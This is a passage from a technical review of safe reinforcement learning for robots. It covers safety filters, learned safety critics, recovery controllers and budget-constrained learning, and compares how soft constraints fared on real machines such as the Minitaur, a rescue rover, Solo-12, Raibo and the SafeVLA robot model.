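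"Model-free" has a narrower meaning here than it does for soft constraints. The filter queries the simulator before every action, and the theorem assumes that the simulator returns the true next state. If a real wall is missing from the simulator, the filter will allow driving into it. Zhao and colleagues leave the effect of such errors to future work. The designer also needs to know the top speed and the braking rate, which are facts about the dynamics.

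### Critics that act as filters

A learned critic can also serve as a filter. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes Recovery RL (2021) as training a safety critic along with two policies. One policy performs the task, and the other takes over to bring the agent back to safety when the critic's risk estimate crosses a threshold. Krasowski and colleagues classify Recovery RL as a probabilistic method. Like a cost critic, its safety critic can't predict kinds of harm that are absent from its data.

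Sue and colleagues train a critic of their own with a special reward. The agent earns between 0 and 1 for each step outside the unsafe region, and more the further away it is. If it enters the region at step t, it receives

− 1 / ( γᵗ (1 − γ) )

The factor γᵗ cancels the discounting that would otherwise shrink a late penalty. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 at the start of an episode and about 2.3 million at step 1,000. The penalty outweighs all the reward the agent could have collected before failing, however late the failure comes. A state's value is therefore negative if failure is unavoidable from it and positive if the agent can stay safe.

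The filter lets an action through if the critic assigns it a value above a threshold, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value. Sue and colleagues prove that a threshold of zero keeps a safe system safe if the critic is perfect. Because a trained critic is imperfect, they raise the threshold until the filter works.

In one simulation, a car had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle, with a threshold of about 67:

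| Method | Average return | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Learned filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large penalty in the reward | −2.1 | 100% |

Among the methods that were always safe, the filter had the highest average return, about two and a half times that of the Lagrangian method, though both methods' returns varied a good deal from run to run. When the filter was applied to a policy trained without it, using a version of PPO, about 1 per cent of episodes were unsafe.

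Sue and colleagues also tried the filter on a real soft robotic limb, made of silicone that bends when electric current heats the metal coils inside it. No one could write down the limb's dynamics, so they moved it at random, recorded the results and trained a simulator on them. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, and the limb was supposed to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. They trained the critic in this simulator and had to raise the threshold to 90 before the filter worked on the real limb. The filter then kept the limb within bounds during a fixed sequence of commands that would otherwise have taken it out of bounds.

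Violations therefore happened in simulation, where they did no harm, while the critic learned what to avoid. But the simulator was a learned dynamics model, trained on movements that no filter had checked. A soft limb can bend too far without damage, but a delivery robot that moved at random to collect data would need an empty building.

### A recovery controller instead of a model

Some machines already have a controller that can return them to a safe state. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, train walking robots in simulation with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot strays too far from an upright stance. The designer sets this limit, which widens as training progresses.

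The takeover creates the same problem as a blocked action. Part of each episode comes from the recovery controller, and a method such as PPO would wrongly treat those steps as the policy's own choices. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the algorithm can simply leave them out of the sum:

∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ], summed over the steps when the policy was in control

The recovery controller's terms drop out of the gradient because, like the transition probabilities in the ordinary policy gradient, they do not depend on θ. The total R(τ) still includes the rewards from the rescue, so the policy can learn from having needed one.

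On three simulated robots, the method reduced falls during training by a factor of 21 to 255 compared with standard PPO, with rewards at least as high. The smallest of these reductions would cut the delivery robot's collisions from 440 to 21. The benefit depends on how good the controller is. On a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7 per cent of rescues ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on the robot with the largest improvement.

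These figures apply only if a recovery controller already exists. If an engineer has to build one from a dynamics model, someone still has to model the dynamics. If the controller has to learn by falling over, those falls belong in the total. Daneshmand and colleagues state that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics, and they do not promise zero falls. Their statement agrees with the example of the two buildings and the goods lift.

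### Learning the dynamics within a budget

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from the same premise, but their algorithm learns a dynamics model from the agent's experience. It samples many versions of the dynamics that are plausible given the data so far. Before each episode, it looks for a policy whose expected cost stays below the budget in every version. As more data come in, the versions become more alike and the agent can act less cautiously. If the best policy would reveal too little about the dynamics, the algorithm requires one that visits less familiar states.

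Here, failing in one simulator with a wet floor would rule a policy out, even if the policy were safe in nine others with dry floors. Training on the average of all ten can hide that failure.

With high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, including the first. The proof needs two pieces of prior knowledge. The designer must supply a rough model with a known limit B on its error, and at least one policy must be safe under all the dynamics within that limit. The algorithm must also draw enough versions for one of them to be close to the truth:

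number of versions ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −n ( B²/2 + κ ) ) )

Here n is the number of state variables, δ is the allowed probability that no version is close enough, and κ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring κ, four state variables need about 9,000 versions and six need nearly half a million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer versions are enough in practice.

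In simulations of a pendulum and a pole mounted on a cart, the algorithm stayed within its budget throughout, while a variant that checked only the average model did not. The algorithm also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive round a stack of tyres to a goal. It improved on its starting policy and stayed within budget in all three runs, while a variant that relied on an average estimate had higher costs.

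The car used a set of neural networks, which the proof does not cover, and its prior knowledge came from drives of the real car that someone had to record before the safe learning could start. The limit applied to the expected total energy the car lost in collisions, so the car could sometimes hit the tyres and still meet the guarantee. Despite its modelling, the method enforces the same kind of limit as PPO-Lagrangian, but it aims to do so from the first episode.

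## How have soft-constraint methods fared on physical machines?

Vignola and colleagues' race car learned partly on the real machine. For legged robots, engineers more often train the policy in simulation and then copy it to the robot, as Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues note in *CaT* (2024). Either way, engineers add other protections, such as padding or a routine that stands the robot up after a fall. These protections may keep a robot undamaged during training even if the constraint it learned does little to protect it.

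### A robot that learned to walk on the floor

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues trained a Minitaur, a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kilograms. It learned entirely on the real machine, without simulated data. The safety constraint limited how far the body could tilt forwards or backwards (pitch) and sideways (roll):

margin = min( 15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll| )

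The learning algorithm was a Lagrangian version of SAC, with one critic for reward and another for this margin. It adjusted λ to keep the average margin at or above zero. As in Wei and colleagues' example, safe steps can cancel out unsafe ones. A robot lying on its side, with a roll of 90 degrees, has a margin of −60 degrees, which four level steps at +15 degrees each would offset. The constraint is soft in Brunke and colleagues' sense, although Ha and colleagues call it hard when they compare it with a fixed penalty.

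The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards on three surfaces:

| Surface | Training area | Training time | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 5 × 2 m | 1.5 hours | 0, 0 and 2 in three runs |
| Memory-foam mattress | 1.85 × 1.3 m | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Doormats with crevices | 2.4 × 2.4 m | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

An earlier system had needed more than a hundred manual resets on flat ground. Most of the improvement came from a scheduler that chose each episode's walking direction to send the robot back towards the middle of its area. In simulation, the robot then left the area only 5 to 10 per cent as often as usual. A hand-written routine, rather than a person, stood the robot up after each fall.

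The tilt constraint was meant to prevent falls. Ha and colleagues report resets for the real robot but counted falls only in simulation. In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times while learning with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. Standing up took over 12 seconds, longer than an episode, so 60 fewer falls would save at least 12 minutes. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, not counting those in the runs needed to find that weight.

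Ha and colleagues also fitted the robot with a safety box and hung its cables from an overhead rod so its legs would not tangle in them. A filter smoothed the motor commands to reduce wear from jerky exploration. A robot that still falls about 40 times would need most of this equipment even with the constraint.

### A rover that rehearsed in a cautious simulator

In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, 2016), a tracked search-and-rescue rover had to learn how to tilt its front and rear flippers while driving over a wooden pallet. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the reward was the distance travelled. A run counted as unsafe if the rover tipped over, hit something hard or struck an object with a delicate part such as a sensor.

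The policy had only six adjustable numbers. The algorithm tried about 150 versions at a time in a simulator and gave each version a weight in the next round of the search. Leaving out the terms for changing surroundings, which this experiment did not use, the weight is proportional to

exp( ( R − λ(1 − S) ) / η )

where R is the reward, S is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, and η sets how strongly the search favours the best runs. The algorithm recalculates λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each batch. If λ is twice η, an unsafe run gets only about 14 per cent of the weight of a safe run with the same reward.

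Pecka and colleagues wanted at least 80 per cent of runs to be safe, but the search usually fell short. Without the constraint, almost no runs were safe, because the fastest way over the pallet ended with a hard landing.

After about 2,000 simulated runs, the researchers did two rounds of ten runs on the real rover, about ten minutes of driving in all. The average reward was 0.80 in simulation, 0.73 in the first real round and 0.85 in the second. The search's target allowed one run in five to be unsafe, or about four of the 20. To avoid this, the researchers tested each policy in the simulator and ran it on the rover only if it passed.

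The researchers designed the simulator to be conservative so that it could serve as a conformant model. Whether it is conservative depends on the weights and friction values they estimated by hand. The learned constraint helped the search find policies worth testing, and the simulator's check protected the rover.

Vignola and colleagues more recently applied the same approach to a race car, although their models come from driving data and their limit allows some expected damage.

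### Legged robots that learn in simulation

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with twelve joints, to cross stairs, a slope and a 24-centimetre platform. Its motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque. They also limited joint speeds, the force of each footstep and contact between the ground and the knees or body, for a total of more than 60 constraint terms.

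Their method has no budget or Lagrange multiplier. When the robot violates a constraint, it loses a share δ of all the reward it would have earned from then on:

δ = the largest value of p × min( excess / largest recent excess, 1 ) over all constraints

If a joint exceeds its limit by 0.5 newton-metres, the largest recent excess is 1 newton-metre, and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.125 and the robot loses an eighth of its future reward. Over three such steps in a row, it loses about a third. Because the penalty is a share of the reward, it doubles when the rewards double, unlike a fixed penalty.

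For most constraints, the researchers raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They set it to 1 for contact and footstep force and call those constraints hard, although nothing stops the robot from violating them. When they set p to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing. A likely reason is that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never received a reward.

Training for the obstacle course took about ten hours on one graphics card. The researchers then tried each version 160 times on the real robot:

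| Version | Successful crossings | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Walking task set as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Walking task set as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style constraints on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

In an hour of crossings, the first version would exceed the torque limit for 18 seconds and the second for about a minute. The first version often would not climb the stairs sideways, so some of its 33 failures were not falls. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the second version explored unsafe behaviour more readily. In the third version, the robot had to keep its body level even while climbing, which made the obstacles harder and may also have strained its motors.

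Cameras around the room tracked the robot's position, and a computer looked up the height of the ground on a map of the course, so the robot did not have to perceive the obstacles itself. The motor controllers also had soft settings that absorbed impacts.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, took their robots outdoors. They trained policies for seven simulated robots, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms, and tested two of them on real machines, the four-legged Raibo and Mini-cheetah. Their method adds a barrier to the reward for each constraint:

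log( d − J_C ) / t

The barrier falls toward negative infinity as the expected cost J_C approaches the budget d, and a smaller t makes it stronger. An untrained robot starts over budget, where the logarithm is undefined, so the algorithm temporarily sets the limit slightly above the robot's current cost. For example, if the budget is 0.025 and the robot's cost is 0.2, the first limit is 0.2005. As the barrier pushes the cost down, the algorithm lowers the limit until it reaches 0.025.

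Raibo walked over slippery hills, piles of leaves and a moving cart. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data, its average costs were 0.007 for joint angles, 0.001 for joint speeds and 0.002 for torque, all well below the budget of 0.025. Each of the twelve joints adds only a twelfth to the cost, so a small average can still mean frequent violations. If only one joint is ever out of range at a time, a joint-angle cost of 0.007 means that some joint is out of range 8.4 per cent of the time, and the budget would allow 30 per cent.

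Kim and colleagues first trained a teacher policy with constraints, giving it information available only in simulation, such as the friction of the ground. They then trained a second network, without any cost signal, to imitate the teacher's safe behavior from the robot's own sensor readings, and used this network on the real robot.

### A robot model that follows written instructions

A vision-language-action model chooses a robot's actions based on camera images and a written instruction. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to one such model that had already learned household tasks by imitation. They measured safety only in simulation.

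The model trained in simulated homes containing five kinds of danger: tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects close together, objects about to fall, and equipment such as hot stoves. Each violation had a cost of 1. The budget was 20 per cent of the cost incurred by FLaRe, a method that trains such models only to complete their tasks, so it depends on how unsafely FLaRe's model behaves.

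The three tasks were to find an object, to pick one up, and to do both in turn:

| Task | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: cost | Costs subtracted from reward: success | Costs subtracted from reward: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 86.5% | 1.9 | 82.2% | 12.4 | 75.0% | 4.8 |
| Pick up | 92.8% | 0.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 91.8% | 7.5 |
| Find and pick up | 63.7% | 8.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 | 45.0% | 18.2 |

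SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 84 per cent lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was slightly higher on each task. In another test, the researchers gave the robots tasks that were almost impossible. FLaRe kept colliding with things, and its average cost rose to 71.7. SafeVLA's average was 2.2, because its robot usually explored for a while and then stopped.

Training took 15 million steps for each of the first two tasks. At one step per second, a real robot would need almost six months per task and would break many things during training. Every violation also has a cost of 1, whether the robot bumps a door or a knife falls. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require higher costs for worse damage.

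They did transfer a policy for the pick-up task to a real two-armed robot, and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They give no number of trials and no measured cost. Unlike the simulated system, the real one used a separate program to turn camera images into object positions and a separate controller to run the motors. The researchers also adjusted the simulator's physics to match the robot's movements. The transfer shows that such a policy can run on a real machine, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail there.

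Later work tries to improve on SafeVLA. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a critic to estimate the region where the robot can still stay safe. The robot maximises reward inside that region and concentrates on recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports 57 per cent lower cost than SafeVLA on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) criticises model-free constrained methods for needing too much data and exploring unsafely. It predicts future costs with a model that generates video of what the robot's actions would do, so it loses the advantage of needing no dynamics model.

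### What the constraints contributed

| Machine | What the learned constraint limited | What else protected the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur | Average tilt | Safety box, overhead cables, smoothed commands, scheduler, stand-up routine, people who reset it |
| Rescue rover | Share of unsafe runs | A simulator check before every real run |
| Solo-12 | Torque, contact and joint movement | Training in simulation, soft motor settings, external cameras |
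| Raibo | Joint movement, contact and posture | Training in simulation on varied terrain |
| Two-armed robot | Collisions and damage to objects | Training in simulation, separate programs for vision and motor control |

Only the first two machines in the table did any learning on hardware, so the others avoided the early failures of training regardless of the algorithm. The learned constraint could affect those robots' behaviour only after transfer.

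Measuring a constraint's effect properly would require running an unconstrained robot on the same hardware. Ha and colleagues made this comparison only in simulation, as did Pecka and colleagues. This is understandable, since the unconstrained rover would probably have landed hard on almost every run. The best estimate of how many falls a constraint prevented during training, a drop from over 100 to about 40, therefore comes from a simulator.

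### Soft ground, falls and local conditions

Some surfaces are hard to simulate, which is one argument for learning on a real machine. Ha and colleagues chose the mattress and the doormats for this reason. A policy trained on flat ground could not walk on either, but after several hours of practice, the robot learned to lift its feet higher on the mattress and to shake a leg free when it caught in a doormat.

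Raibo's results weaken this argument. The robot crossed soft ground and leaves without having trained on them, because its simulated training had covered so many kinds of terrain. Kim and colleagues measured their simulated policies after 1.6 billion steps, which would take a real robot about 185 days at 100 steps per second. The Minitaur needed only 200,000 steps on its mattress. Training on the real surface takes far less experience, but it produces a policy for one surface.

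A second argument, that a sturdy robot can withstand falls, holds for the 7-kilogram Minitaur but weakens quickly as robots get larger. A fall releases about 14 joules if the Minitaur's centre of mass drops 20 centimetres, but about 1,200 joules if a 135-kilogram robot's drops 90 centimetres. The same 40 falls by the larger robot could damage it and the floor and injure anyone nearby. Padding and a lighter design might do more than a better algorithm to make such training practical.

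Learning on site can also correct what a simulator gets wrong. The rescue rover's reward rose from 0.73 to 0.85 after one update based on ten real runs. The results varied widely between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the update needed only a few minutes of driving. A designer who wants to repeat this safely needs something like the cautious simulator, and building one removes part of the reason for using a soft constraint.

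Soft constraints also simplify reward design, a benefit that has little to do with avoiding accidents. Engineers can state a limit on torque or joint speed in physical units instead of tuning a penalty. Kim and colleagues used three reward terms, compared with up to 14 in earlier work, and adjusted only one reward weight from robot to robot. This benefit remains even if something else enforces the limits during operation.

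### Wear, bystanders and missing guarantees

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that real attempts use up time, equipment and human effort, and that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. The Minitaur's constraint signal recorded only tilt, so λ would not have risen in response to motor wear. Ha and colleagues dealt with wear separately, by smoothing the commands. Solo-12's limits on torque and acceleration show that a designer can include some causes of wear in the constraint, as long as the robot or its simulator can measure them.

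A more serious problem is that none of the constraints in these projects concerns contact with a person. They cover falls, joints, motors, furniture, household objects and, for the race car, collisions with tyres. Raibo's controller sensed only the robot's own body and followed commands for speed and direction, so someone or something else had to steer it away from people. The experiments therefore give little guidance on a delivery robot that works among people.

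Soft constraints also do not guarantee safety. *VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA because it does not enforce limits while the robot is operating, and proposes a separate safety layer that needs no further training. Short tests cannot provide a guarantee either. Walking for 25 minutes without falling would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a robot falls less than once every eight minutes on average.

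The lack of a guarantee matters less for limits that the hardware can enforce. A motor controller can cap torque regardless of the policy's output, and Pecka and colleagues note that motor drivers often prevent impossible joint positions. A learned constraint is still useful there because it teaches the robot to do its task without hitting those limits. But motor drivers can't enforce limits that depend on the robot's surroundings, such as not stepping on someone's foot.

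The policy may also meet conditions that it did not train for. SafeVLA's budget for finding objects was about 2.3, and its measured cost in familiar surroundings was 1.9. When the researchers changed the lighting, materials or colours, the cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, over budget each time. Zhang and colleagues regard the safety benefit as largely preserved, and the cost did stay far below FLaRe's 12.4. That is good enough if the aim is to reduce accidents, but not if the designer meant the budget as a real limit. Variety in training matters a great deal here, since the cost was 5.0 when the researchers trained the model only in plain single rooms.

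The evidence from real robots is mixed. The Go1 used by As and colleagues far exceeded its joint-angle budget after ordinary training with domain randomisation, while Kim and colleagues' Raibo stayed within a similar budget. The robots, tasks and limits differed, so there could be several explanations. One is that Kim and colleagues' barrier keeps the policy some way below its budget, so it can still meet the budget despite some simulator error, while a Lagrangian method tends to settle close to the budget. In simulation, Raibo's joint-angle cost was 0.015 against a budget of 0.025. It fell to 0.004 when the researchers made the barrier ten times stronger and rose to 0.023 when they made it ten times weaker.
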